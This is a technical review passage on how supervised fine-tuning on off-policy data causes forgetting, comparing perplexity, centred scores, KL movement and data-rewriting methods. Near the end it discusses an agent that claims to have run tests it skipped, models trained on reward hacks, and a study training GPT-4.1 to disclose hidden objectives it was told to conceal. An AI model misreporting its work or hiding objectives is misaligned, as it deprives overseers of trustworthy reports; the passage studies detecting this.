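The centred log-likelihood, which adds the entropy to the log-probability, should identify most of the confident conflicts, since their scores are very negative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this by training only on tokens that scored above a threshold. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and quantitative benchmarks.

| Tokens kept | Qwen Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
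|---|---|---|
| Score above −1 | 52.72 | 55.67 |
| Score above −5 | 54.97 | 59.13 |
| Score above −10 | 52.78 | 52.48 |

Keeping tokens above −5 worked best for both models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the strictest threshold removes hard but useful tokens, while the loosest lets in harmful noise. The strictest threshold also removes ordinary text. At the four-token position from earlier, it would exclude the third and fourth tokens, which the policy generates 10% of the time.

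Much of the advantage comes from one benchmark, Aqua. Without it, the smaller model's averages are 52.0, 52.6 and 50.4, so −5 is hardly better than −1. The larger model's are 54.0, 56.5 and 53.2, so the order is the same but the gaps are smaller. The test also doesn't directly measure forgetting, because all six benchmarks measure the kind of skill the training was meant to improve. It shows that very low centred scores can mark tokens that make learning worse.

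These filters would affect the rewritten sentence in the bug-fixing example very differently. A typical token in that sentence has a log-probability of −3.0 at a position with an entropy of 0.30 nats.

| Rule | Value for a typical edited token | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mask perplexity above 2.5 | 20 | Masked |
| Mask perplexity above 1,000 | 20 | Trained on |
| Keep centred scores above −1 | −2.7 | Masked |
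| Keep centred scores above −5 | −2.7 | Trained on |
| Weight by entropy | 0.30 nats | Trained on at about 0.1 of normal weight |

The rule that worked best for Wu and colleagues would remove the sentence the developer wants the model to learn. Entropy weighting would treat the edited and kept tokens alike in this example, because every token has the same entropy. In real text, it would suppress an edit most where the policy was most certain of its old claim. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise against using their method to overwrite a model's confident beliefs. Masking the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy also reduced their 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 69.3 to 65.6, so those tokens contain useful information even in ordinary training data.

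### Cases where perplexity was a poor guide

The strongest evidence against perplexity as a predictor comes from a study of off-model SFT that included the experiment of training models on their own pirate-style answers. The researchers also trained several student models on other models' answers to general chat prompts, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores for instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some students became much worse at competition mathematics, especially on harder problems. Few of the training prompts involved mathematics, and removing those made no difference.

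Perplexity under the student correlated only weakly with the damage. Training students on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model did much less harm than training them on the chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity. The pirate answers, which must have been improbable under a normal prompt, are a similar case.

Qwen models lost mathematical ability even after training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a weak teacher does not fully explain the damage either.

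The damage was often confined to the context in which the student had learned the foreign text. In one experiment, half the training examples were labeled "mode A" and contained the student's own answers, while the other half were labeled "mode B" and contained the teacher's. The trained student reasoned normally in mode A and badly in mode B. Most of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). When all the weights were trained instead, the damage was still confined to mode B in the two Qwen students tested, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse in both modes.

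A small amount of SFT on chat answers that the student had written before the off-model training usually restored most of its mathematical performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. A large drop in benchmark scores therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the ability.

### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers' explanation is that off-model SFT makes a student reason in a style it uses poorly. Style here means the phrases, steps, checks and notation that a model habitually uses to solve a problem. Qwen models, for example, normally use mathematical notation and headings, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A model that learned to solve problems in its own style through reinforcement learning might do worse in another.

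This fits the pattern of damage, because long mathematical solutions depend on reasoning while multiple-choice answers may need only one token. Two interventions also support it. A damaged student performed better when its solution started with text from the original model. The researchers also trained models that can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. Training these models on off-model answers with reasoning turned off did less damage when reasoning was turned back on for the tests, since the training had never changed how the models wrote their reasoning.

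The researchers call each piece of their evidence weak and their conclusion tentative. Several follow-up experiments used only the small Llama model as the teacher, so they don't show whether the same holds for a stronger teacher's style. We would also expect quick recovery after other shallow changes, such as a habit of giving shorter answers.

Some results fit the explanation less well. Showing the student examples of the teacher's style during training, then removing them at test time, should stop it from adopting that style generally. This prevented damage in some students but was less effective in others. Giving a damaged student up to 64 attempts at each problem narrowed the gap with the original model but did not close it. Reinforcement learning did not consistently restore performance.

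The idea also needs a way to identify a harmful style before training. Pirate talk is very unfamiliar to these models, yet it did little harm, probably because a model can add pirate phrases while barely changing its usual sequence of steps and checks. But unless researchers can measure reasoning habits separately from surface wording, they can make this explanation fit almost any result after the fact.

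### How the findings may fit together

Wu and colleagues compared versions of the same training set, or different answers to the same questions, while the off-model study compared many pairs of teachers and students. Removing a few improbable tokens can reduce the harm from one dataset even if average perplexity ranks datasets from different sources poorly.

A policy may also learn a foreign reasoning style most easily from improbable tokens. A few low-likelihood tokens, such as conjunctions and transitions, distinguish one source from another. If these tokens determine how a solution proceeds, masking them would let the policy keep its own style. Perplexity would then predict damage when the surprising tokens change how the policy reasons, but not when they are arbitrary numbers or pirate phrases.

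The damage from training on bare answers fits this account. A model that learned to give a final answer immediately could easily fall from 90.1 to 21.8 on school mathematics without losing its knowledge of arithmetic. A direct test would be to train the damaged model briefly on its own earlier chat answers and see whether its score recovers.

The number lists may be a problem for raw perplexity but not for the centred score. Suppose that, given the task, the policy assigns equal probability to all 900 three-digit numbers. Each number then has a high NLL of 6.8 nats, but the entropy is also 6.8 nats, so the centred score is zero. This inference is untested, and the student may assign some numbers higher probability than others, in which case another model's choices could still score below zero. Scoring the lists under the student and adding the entropy would show whether they do.

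The pirate answers would still be a problem for the centred score even if the number lists turned out to be typical. Under a normal prompt, the policy probably puts nearly all its probability on other openings, so a pirate greeting should have a very negative score. Later pirate phrases may score closer to zero because the greeting makes them more likely. A few tokens with very negative scores apparently did little harm, so a low centred score cannot be sufficient for capability loss.

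### Measuring how far training moved the policy

The scores so far describe the training data before the policy has learned from it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, instead compare the policy before training, $\pi_0$, with the policy after training, $\pi_\theta$. They average the KL divergence over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

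In one study, researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The SFT data included reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting on unrelated benchmarks than SFT, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. A quadratic function of the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting between the trained models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

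Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a much simpler test. They trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing and compared several possible predictors of it over many runs.

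| Predictor, measured after training | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the trained network | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

A high $R^2$ alone does not show that movement causes forgetting, because longer or more aggressive training could increase both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore designed correct labels that followed the network's own preferences among the correct digits, so that training on them would move the network as little as possible. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting less did not depend on using reinforcement learning.

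### Why distance and movement can disagree

SFT reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ by making the editor's text more probable. The data's distance from the policy before training, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is fixed once the developer has chosen the data and the starting checkpoint. The distance the policy moves during training, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, also depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which tokens count towards the loss.

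In Wu and colleagues' learning-rate experiment, training on the same Python answers caused a 34.7% loss at one learning rate and a 1.6% loss at another. No score that depends only on the text and the starting policy could have predicted that difference.

Probable text can also move a policy a long way. Recall the policy that opens half its solutions with "First" and half with "Let", and the editor who always writes "First". Each edited opening has an NLL of 0.69 nats and a centred score of zero, so it looks perfectly ordinary. If training raises the probability of "First" to 99%, the movement is

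$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} = 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

Conversely, a very improbable sentence will hardly move the policy if the developer masks it or stops training early. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the whole training procedure, and it can't be used to screen a dataset before training. A developer can still estimate it early by training on a small part of the data and measuring the KL divergence on held-out prompts.

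### How reliable is movement as a predictor?

Later results show a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues found. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which would account for only 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. Reinforcement learning again had smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than SFT, but a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The KL estimates came from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be measurement error.

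Reducing the movement directly has also given mixed results. *PG-SFT* (2026) describes SFT on agent trajectories with an added penalty for KL divergence from the original model. On 120 held-out trajectories, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.0732 to 0.0431 while the model fitted the data about equally well, but the model did not retain its other abilities better. Diao and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which reduced the average drop in general test scores from 4.6 to 1.5 points in their 4-billion-parameter model. In their other two models, the drop was slightly larger than with ordinary SFT.

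One reason may be that the KL divergence counts every change in the output distribution, whether or not it affects an ability. A model that has learned to answer ordinary prompts like a pirate has presumably moved a long way on those prompts, but the off-model study found little loss of capability. The predicted damage would also depend on which prompts the developer used to measure the KL divergence. In the experiment with two modes, for example, the student should have moved much further in mode B than in mode A. Neither case is a confirmed exception to Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, because the argument assumes how large the KL divergence was, and no one has compared it with the damage in those experiments.

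## Choosing or rewriting data to lie closer to the policy

Low likelihood may accompany forgetting without causing it; the cause could be something else, such as a foreign reasoning style. A more direct test is to move the training text closer to the policy and see whether forgetting decreases. Several groups have done this, but mostly to get better training data, so they usually changed other things besides the distance.

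### Selecting answers by likelihood

The approach that takes the least compute is to select from existing texts without rewriting them. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes GRAPE, a method that takes several candidate answers to each instruction, scores them under the model the developer is about to train, and keeps the most probable one. Scoring takes one pass through the model per candidate. The instructions stay fixed, so the method can't reduce the distance by dropping hard questions. In the paper's experiments, training on low-probability answers to the same instructions hurt performance.

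Ranking candidate answers by their likelihood under the policy can give different results depending on whether the developer uses total or average log-probability. A 200-token answer averaging −0.5 nats per token has a total of −100, while a 500-token answer averaging −0.3 has a total of −150. The short answer therefore ranks higher by total, and the long one by average. Candidates can also differ in quality and style, so if choosing the likelier answer improves results, its closeness to the policy isn't necessarily the reason.

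Zhao and colleagues used the policy's own answers where they could. They took about 48,000 mathematics problems with reference solutions and sampled ten answers to each. If any were correct, they kept one of the correct answers at random. If none were, they showed the model the reference solution, told it to solve the problem in its own way, and sampled ten more. If none of those were correct either, they kept the reference solution. The table gives average log-probabilities under Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

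| Problems | Number | Reference solution | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | 28,752 | −184 | −83 |
| Solved after reading the reference | 11,620 | −281 | −259 |
| Never solved | 7,634 | −296 | None |

These figures must be totals over whole answers, because no sensible text averages −184 nats per token. Some of the change may therefore come from differences in answer length. The replacements were much more probable than the originals on problems the model had solved unaided, but only 21 nats more probable on problems where it had needed the reference.

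The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, for ordinary SFT and for DFT, the probability-weighted version.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the references | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| SFT after replacement | 30.3% | 19.1% |
| DFT on the references | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| DFT after replacement | 42.0% | 24.1% |

SFT on the reference solutions made Llama worse at mathematics, and replacing most of them turned the loss into a gain. This result is the only evidence here about capability loss, because all five benchmarks test the skill the data was supposed to teach. The tests also sampled at temperature 1, where a model can lose points when the sampler draws an unlikely token. Training on a model's own correct answers probably makes its predictions more certain, which would raise its score at that temperature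 even if its mathematics had not improved.

The gain in accuracy was not proportional to the reduction in distance. Across the whole Qwen dataset, the average log-probability rose from −225 to −160, and the model's unaided solutions account for 92% of that rise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced original solutions only with these unaided ones and trained with DFT, accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Using only the guided rewrites as replacements raised it by 1.7 points, about four-fifths as much, with about a twelfth of the reduction in distance. Differences of this size could change with another training run, but one plausible reason is that the guided rewrites taught the model to solve problems it could not already solve.

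### Rewarding a rewriter for likelihood

The guided rewrites moved so little partly because the model wrote them with the reference solution in its prompt. Wang, Jian and colleagues tried to fix this by training the rewriter with reinforcement learning. For each problem, the rewriter produces ten versions of the reference solution, and each version earns the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\big).$$

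The first factor is 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge model accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The distance reward $r_{\text{dist}}$ is higher for rewrites whose average NLL, given only the question, is lower than that of the other acceptable rewrites of the same problem. The diversity reward $r_{\text{div}}$ is higher for rewrites that differ in meaning from the others. The constants $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ weight the two rewards.

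They trained the rewriter on 50,000 mathematics problems, used it to rewrite the solutions to another 50,000, and kept the reference solution wherever a rewrite failed the check. They then ran ordinary SFT on the result. They measured distance by the training loss, which at the first step is the average NLL. The loss started noticeably lower than with the reference solutions or with rewrites from a fixed prompt.

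| Model and test | Before | SFT on references | Fixed-prompt rewrites | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 12.4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, other subjects | 27.3 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 18.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, other subjects | 45.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 10.6 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
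| Mistral 7B, other subjects | 40.5 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 37.6 |

The abstract reports an average reduction in forgetting of 12.34%, which is a difference in percentage points. Scores on other subjects fell by an average of 18.0% with the reference solutions and 5.7% with the trained rewriter, so the rewriter removed about two-thirds of the forgetting.

The comparison with fixed-prompt rewrites is not quite fair, because the trained rewriter also passed the correctness check more often (for the 3-billion-parameter model, 75% of the time against 66%) and so left fewer reference solutions in the data. Wang, Jian and colleagues make a better comparison by training the same rewriter with different rewards. These results are for the 3-billion-parameter model.

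| Rewards in addition to correctness | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.07 | 39.23 |
| Diversity | 20.73 | 39.37 |
| Likelihood | 20.18 | 40.93 |
| Likelihood and diversity | 21.12 | 43.14 |

The best evidence that closeness itself helps comes from adding the likelihood reward with the diversity reward already in place. This raised the score on other subjects by 3.8 points, while the share of rewrites that passed the check barely changed (74.6% to 75.0%). Without the diversity reward, the gain was only 1.7 points. A rewriter rewarded only for likelihood may settle on a few safe phrasings, each typical of the policy but much less varied than the policy's own answers, and average NLL wouldn't show that loss of variety.

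Closeness to the policy also helped little when the rewrite was wrong. In a variant that rewarded likelihood and diversity even for rewrites that failed the correctness check, the mathematics score fell to 19.5, while the score on other subjects stayed about the same.

### A dial between correctness and closeness

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a method in which the developer can set how close the rewrite should be. Hinted Decoding runs one model on two prompts at the same time. One prompt contains the question and the reference answer, and the model under that prompt is the imitator. The other contains only the question. If $p_I$ and $p_m$ are the two next-token distributions, the sampler draws each token from a mixture of them:

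$$p_{\text{mix}}(v) \propto p_I(v)^{1-\lambda}\; p_m(v)^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \min\!\left(1,\; \beta\,\frac{H_I}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

$H_I$ is the imitator's entropy, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and β is the strength the developer chooses. The division by $\ln|V|$ comes from the appendix, and the main text omits it. Without it, the same β would be about twelve times as strong for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

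Suppose the imitator gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and the question-only policy gives them 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The imitator's entropy is 1.37 nats, so with β = 5 the weight λ is 0.57, and the mixture is 0.43, 0.35, 0.16 and 0.06. If the imitator is instead nearly certain, perhaps because the next token is a number from the reference answer, its entropy is close to zero and the mixture matches the imitator's distribution almost exactly. Uncertain positions more often involve choices of wording, and there the mixture gives the policy more weight.

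Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive the rule by rewarding tokens with high centred scores. The entropy in that score is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels, and raw log-probability would give the same rule. The optimum they derive is the mixture sampled at temperature $1-\lambda$, which would favour likely tokens more strongly than the mixture itself, though they describe the two as equivalent. The rule they use is probably better, because it is less likely to produce text that is too probable.

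To see what is lost when answers are rewritten to lie closer to the policy, they rewrote answers at different strengths for the questions in the earlier table of centred scores. The model had failed all of these questions. Rewriting with the imitator alone is the self-distillation in that table.

| How the model wrote the text | Average centred score | Tokens scoring −5 or lower | Correct answers |
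|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (imitator alone) | −0.113 | 2.26% | 100% |
| β = 1 | −0.064 | 0.64% | 91.7% |
| β = 3 | −0.058 | 0.65% | 95.8% |
| β = 5 | −0.016 | 0.43% | 70.8% |
| β = 10 | +0.048 | 0.15% | 54.2% |
| Normal answer at temperature 0.3 | +0.052 | 0.03% | 0% |

Between β = 0 and β = 3, the average score moved halfway to zero and most of the very improbable tokens disappeared, while accuracy fell by only about 4 points. At β = 10, the text scored almost the same as the model's normal answers, but nearly half of it was wrong. The last row shows that, on questions the policy can't answer, text that is exactly typical of the policy is usually wrong.

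The accuracy figures are rough. They are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had 24 questions. If so, the 54.2% accuracy comes from 13 correct answers and has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 72%.

One of their examples shows how a mixture can carry over the useful part of a reference. The problem is to find the sum of the squares of an equation's four solutions. The reference solution uses a known formula for the sum and product of a quadratic's roots, and has an average centred score of −0.25. In its own answer, which scores +0.04, the model computes each root, squares it by hand and makes a mistake in the last line. The mixture begins like the model's own answer, with the same headings and roots, then switches to the identity $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = (x_1 + x_2)^2 - 2x_1x_2$ and gets the right answer, scoring +0.03.

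### Conflicting baselines for Hinted Decoding

The benefit of training on these mixtures is less clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, kept the policy's own answer wherever its first attempt was correct, and used Hinted Decoding for the rest. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ between the main table and the appendix.

| Training text | Competition mathematics, main / appendix | Other mathematics, main / appendix | Unrelated tests, main / appendix |
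|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 / 33.6 | 52.3 / 53.5 | 61.8 / 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 30.1 / 15.1 | 48.3 / 25.3 | 59.9 / 56.9 |
| Own answers and Hinted Decoding | 36.6 / 34.1 | 53.4 / 53.9 | 60.3 / 61.2 |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. Part of it looks like a copying error. In the main table, the scores on unrelated tests after SFT, DFT and entropy weighting are 59.93, 56.08 and 60.21. The appendix gives the same three numbers for a different model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Such an error wouldn't explain the gap in the mathematics scores, which may come from different training runs or settings.

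The text closer to the policy gives better results in both versions, but the size of the benefit differs. On unrelated tests, it beats DeepSeek-R1's solutions by 0.4 points in the main table and 4.3 in the appendix. The discrepancy also weakens the evidence for the small advantage of entropy weighting mentioned earlier, because in the appendix entropy weighting scores 55.9 on the unrelated tests, one point below ordinary SFT.

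Comparing Hinted Decoding only with the imitator avoids the disputed baseline and holds more constant, because the same model wrote all the text and both datasets contain the same correct rollouts. In the main table, Hinted Decoding beat the imitator by 1.5 points on competition mathematics and 1.0 on other mathematics, but by only 0.05 on unrelated tests. Across the three models in that table, its average advantage on unrelated tests was about 0.1 points. These results suggest that moving a rewrite closer to the policy's distribution can make it better training data, but they give little evidence that it protects against forgetting more than ordinary self-written rewrites do.

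It also matters which parts of the text move closer to the policy. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 for every token, all three settings did worse on both kinds of mathematics than the imitator alone. A constant weight pulls numbers and key steps, as well as wording, towards the policy's habits, which had led to wrong answers on these questions.

### Teaching new facts

A mathematics solution can have many correct wordings, and the policy may already be able to produce most of the steps. A new fact allows less rewording, because the policy can't predict a name it has never seen. *MIXSD* (2026) tests this case with invented people, places and organisations. The method takes each token of the training answer from the model with the fact in its prompt, with probability $1-\lambda$, or from the same model without the fact, with probability $\lambda$. Software checks that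 the finished text still gives the right answer, and the developer then trains on it as usual.

Each cell below gives the percentage of facts that the trained model recalled, followed by its average score on five unrelated benchmarks.

| Training text | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Fixed answers | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
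| Mixed, λ = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

The mixed text prevented most of the forgetting in the two larger models. Most of the benefit was already present at λ = 0, when the model wrote each answer itself with the fact in its prompt. The method also worked when the new facts contradicted ones the model already held, the case where Diao and colleagues advise against entropy weighting. At λ = 0.3, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models kept more than 90% of their scores on unrelated tests.

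Average NLL fell sharply, but mainly because the answers got longer. *MIXSD* counts the tokens that the original model gives a probability below $e^{-8}$, about 1 in 3,000.

| Model | Fixed answers | Mixed, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 818 (33.2%) | 853 (7.8%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 572 (27.7%) | 1,492 (3.8%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,027 (41.7%) | 959 (5.4%) |

Dividing the counts by the percentages shows that the mixed answers were 4 to 19 times as long. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the number of very improbable tokens more than doubled, while the drop in scores on unrelated tests shrank from 39.4 points to 8.4. The model needed those improbable tokens to learn the facts, but the mixed text surrounded them with thousands of ordinary ones.

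This points to an explanation other than distance. The fixed answers were short statements without reasoning, and models trained on them often then answered everything that way. *MIXSD* sorts the errors that the 1.7-billion-parameter model made on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on a larger set of invented facts. About half of the errors mentioned one of the invented entities, and another 48% were brief answers with no reasoning. With mixed text, these made up at most 3.4% and 0.6% of errors, respectively. Longer answers in the model's own style may protect it by preserving its habit of reasoning, which bare final answers seemed to destroy in the earlier experiments on mathematics.

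Two results from the smallest model suggest that closeness to the policy may not be enough to prevent forgetting. At λ = 0, its training text had far fewer improbable tokens than the fixed answers (13.2% compared with 33.2%), yet the model forgot more. Training on the model's own rollouts, with a copy that had the fact in its prompt scoring each token, was worse still, and the trained model's average on unrelated tests was 5.1. In the larger models, the same method did better than training on fixed answers.

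### Movement in sensitive directions

*MIXSD* also measures where in the network training makes its changes. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights, and let $F_i$ be the Fisher information of weight $i$, which is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect the model's log-likelihood. The alignment ratio compares the average sensitivity of the weights that moved with the average over all $d$ weights:

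$$R = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2 \,/\, \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^2}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i F_i}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that training mostly changed sensitive weights. Over about 40 checkpoints for each model, the correlation between $R$ and forgetting was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The correlation between forgetting and the total size of the change was only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10.

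Mixed text usually lowered $R$, but the sensitive weights did not always move less. Multiplying $R$ by the squared size of the change gives the total movement in sensitive directions, up to a constant for each model. For the 4-billion-parameter model learning invented facts, that product rose from about 28 with fixed answers to 44 with λ = 0.3, although forgetting fell. The product also rose in the other two models on the same facts, but it fell on the paper's other two tasks. In one case $R$ itself rose, from 1.25 to 1.39, when the 8-billion-parameter model learned new arithmetic operations, although the loss on unrelated tests fell from 18.7 points to 5.6.

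The sensitivity estimates also came from questions in the same five benchmarks that measured forgetting, so the ratio may be worse at predicting damage to skills that the developer didn't think to include in the estimates. Like the KL divergence between the original and trained models, the ratio can be computed only after some training.

### What changed besides the distance

None of these experiments changed the distance and nothing else.

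| Comparison | What else changed, or may have |
|---|---|
| Likeliest candidate against less likely ones (*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*) | Quality, length and style |
| Model's own and guided solutions against references (Zhao and colleagues) | Writer, style and probably length |
| Trained rewriter against references (Wang, Jian and colleagues) | Writer, style and variety |
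| Rewriter with and without the likelihood reward (Wang, Jian and colleagues) | Style and possibly length |
| Hinted Decoding against the imitator alone (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | Style and the share of correct rewrites |
| Mixed text against fixed answers (*MIXSD*) | Length, style and the presence of reasoning |

Correctness is the least worrying difference in most rows because the researchers checked the final answers. Length and style are harder to separate from distance. Text in the policy's style will have a lower NLL almost by definition, so it may not make sense to ask for a change in distance without a change in style.

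Length is easier to control. A developer could sample many correct rewrites of each reference solution, pair those of similar length, and train one model on the rewrite in each pair that is more likely under the policy and another model on the less likely one. If the first model forgot less, neither length nor correctness could explain the difference. The experiment with and without the likelihood reward comes closest to this test, and it showed a benefit.

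### Why the closest data may teach least

The closest possible training text is a random sample of the policy's own output, which teaches nothing on average. Own rollouts become useful only when the developer selects among them. Suppose the policy writes an acceptable answer with probability $p$. Of all the ways to produce only acceptable answers, the one closest to the policy is to sample from it and throw away the failures. Its KL divergence from the policy is

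$$\sum_{y\ \text{acceptable}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)/p}{\pi(y)} = -\ln p.$$

This is the smallest distance at which the data can be reliably correct.

| How often the policy succeeds | Smallest possible distance |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 nats |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.1 nats |
| 1 time in 10 | 2.3 nats |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |

Text on problems the policy already solves can be very close to the policy's distribution, but the policy has little left to learn from it. A developer who ranks answers to a mixed set of problems by likelihood and keeps the top half will therefore tend to keep answers to the easy ones. GRAPE avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question.

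In their success-only experiment, Wang, Jian and colleagues removed about 12,500 reference solutions from the full dataset, all for problems on which the rewriter had failed. Removing them raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on other subjects from 43.2 to 43.7 and lowered its mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.3. These results suggest a small trade-off in which training on the distant reference solutions slightly improved mathematics but slightly worsened performance on other subjects, though other effects of training on less data could also explain both changes.

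Moving data closer to the policy can also sharply reduce what the model learns without better preserving its other abilities. In *MIXSD*'s experiment on new arithmetic operations, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those operations from 89.1% to 56.6%, while its average on unrelated tests stayed at about 79. Real facts were harder to teach at any setting. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, the same model learned 18.8% of the answers from fixed text but only 10.5% from mixed text at λ = 0.3. Part of that gap may arise because the method discards a question if ten retries don't produce a correct answer.

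Most of the distance in ordinary reference solutions also seems avoidable. By the formula, even a problem that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts requires only 6.9 nats, whereas Zhao and colleagues' references were on average 101 nats less probable than the model's own solutions on problems it could solve. Most of that gap probably comes from wording and length rather than mathematics. Sampling is the practical limit, because finding a success takes about $1/p$ attempts. For an invented name, $1/p$ is far too large for sampling to be feasible, so the improbable tokens have to stay.

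The edited sentence in the bug-fixing example is a much easier case. Its log-weight was −40, which is far from the policy for a plain admission that the agent ran one test file. If the policy would produce some form of this admission once in 200 attempts, the smallest possible distance is 5.3 nats. The developer could sample a few hundred sentences from the policy at that point in the summary and keep a true one, which would take several thousand tokens. If none is true, the policy very rarely produces the admission there, and the developer will have to accept more distant text.

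## Do the metrics predict inconsistent behaviour?

A model can keep an acceptable average score and still behave inconsistently. After off-model training, for example, the student reasoned normally in mode A but badly in mode B. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, describes three kinds of inconsistency: different behaviour in different task settings, behaviour that departs from the training objective, and explanations that don't match the model's reasoning. A developer who trains a model on edited trajectories needs to know whether it gives the same answer when irrelevant context changes, whether its reports match its behaviour, and whether it acts the same way after an edited history as after its own.

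### Turning consistency into scores

Researchers can score answers by asking a model the same question many times, with or without irrelevant changes, and sorting the replies by the position they take. The spread is the entropy of these positions, calculated from their shares just as it is from token probabilities. It is zero if every reply agrees and 0.33 nats if nine in ten do. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found an average of 0.06 nats for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Models fine-tuned on narrow data scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. The two least coherent, trained on reward hacks and insecure code, also lost 20 and 16 points on grade-school mathematics, while most of the others lost none, so some of the incoherence in those two may be lost ability.

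*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts an agent's distinct action sequences over repeated runs of one task. The average count ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The count can rise but never fall as runs are added, so comparisons need the same number of runs. An agent can also be consistently wrong. On hard tasks, the automatic scorer marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as incorrect, although about 30% of those marks were mistaken.

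A score for honest reports has to penalise false confessions as well as false denials. One option is discrimination:

$$D = P(\text{admits an error} \mid \text{answer wrong}) - P(\text{admits an error} \mid \text{answer right}).$$

A model that always confesses scores zero, as does one that never does.

To score a rewritten history, a developer can reuse the earlier test by letting the policy continue from both versions and measuring the distance between the outcomes. Suppose that in the bug-fixing example, the agent admits in one history that it ran only one test file, and the other history has the same admission in the editor's words. If the agent then runs the remaining tests in 70 of 100 continuations after its own wording and 40 of 100 after the editor's, the total variation distance is 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.07. The two histories must carry the same information, because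 it is sensible for an agent to run more tests after admitting that it skipped some than after claiming to have run them all.

### Training a model to admit its own errors or foreign ones

The closest thing to a controlled test of how distance relates to consistency involves honest self-reports. *Spilling the Beans* introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on dialogues where it answers a factual question, falsely in half of them, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. After training on 770 such dialogues, GPT-4.1 admitted to hidden objectives despite instructions in its system prompt to conceal them. Its F1 score for disclosing them rose from 0 to 0.98.

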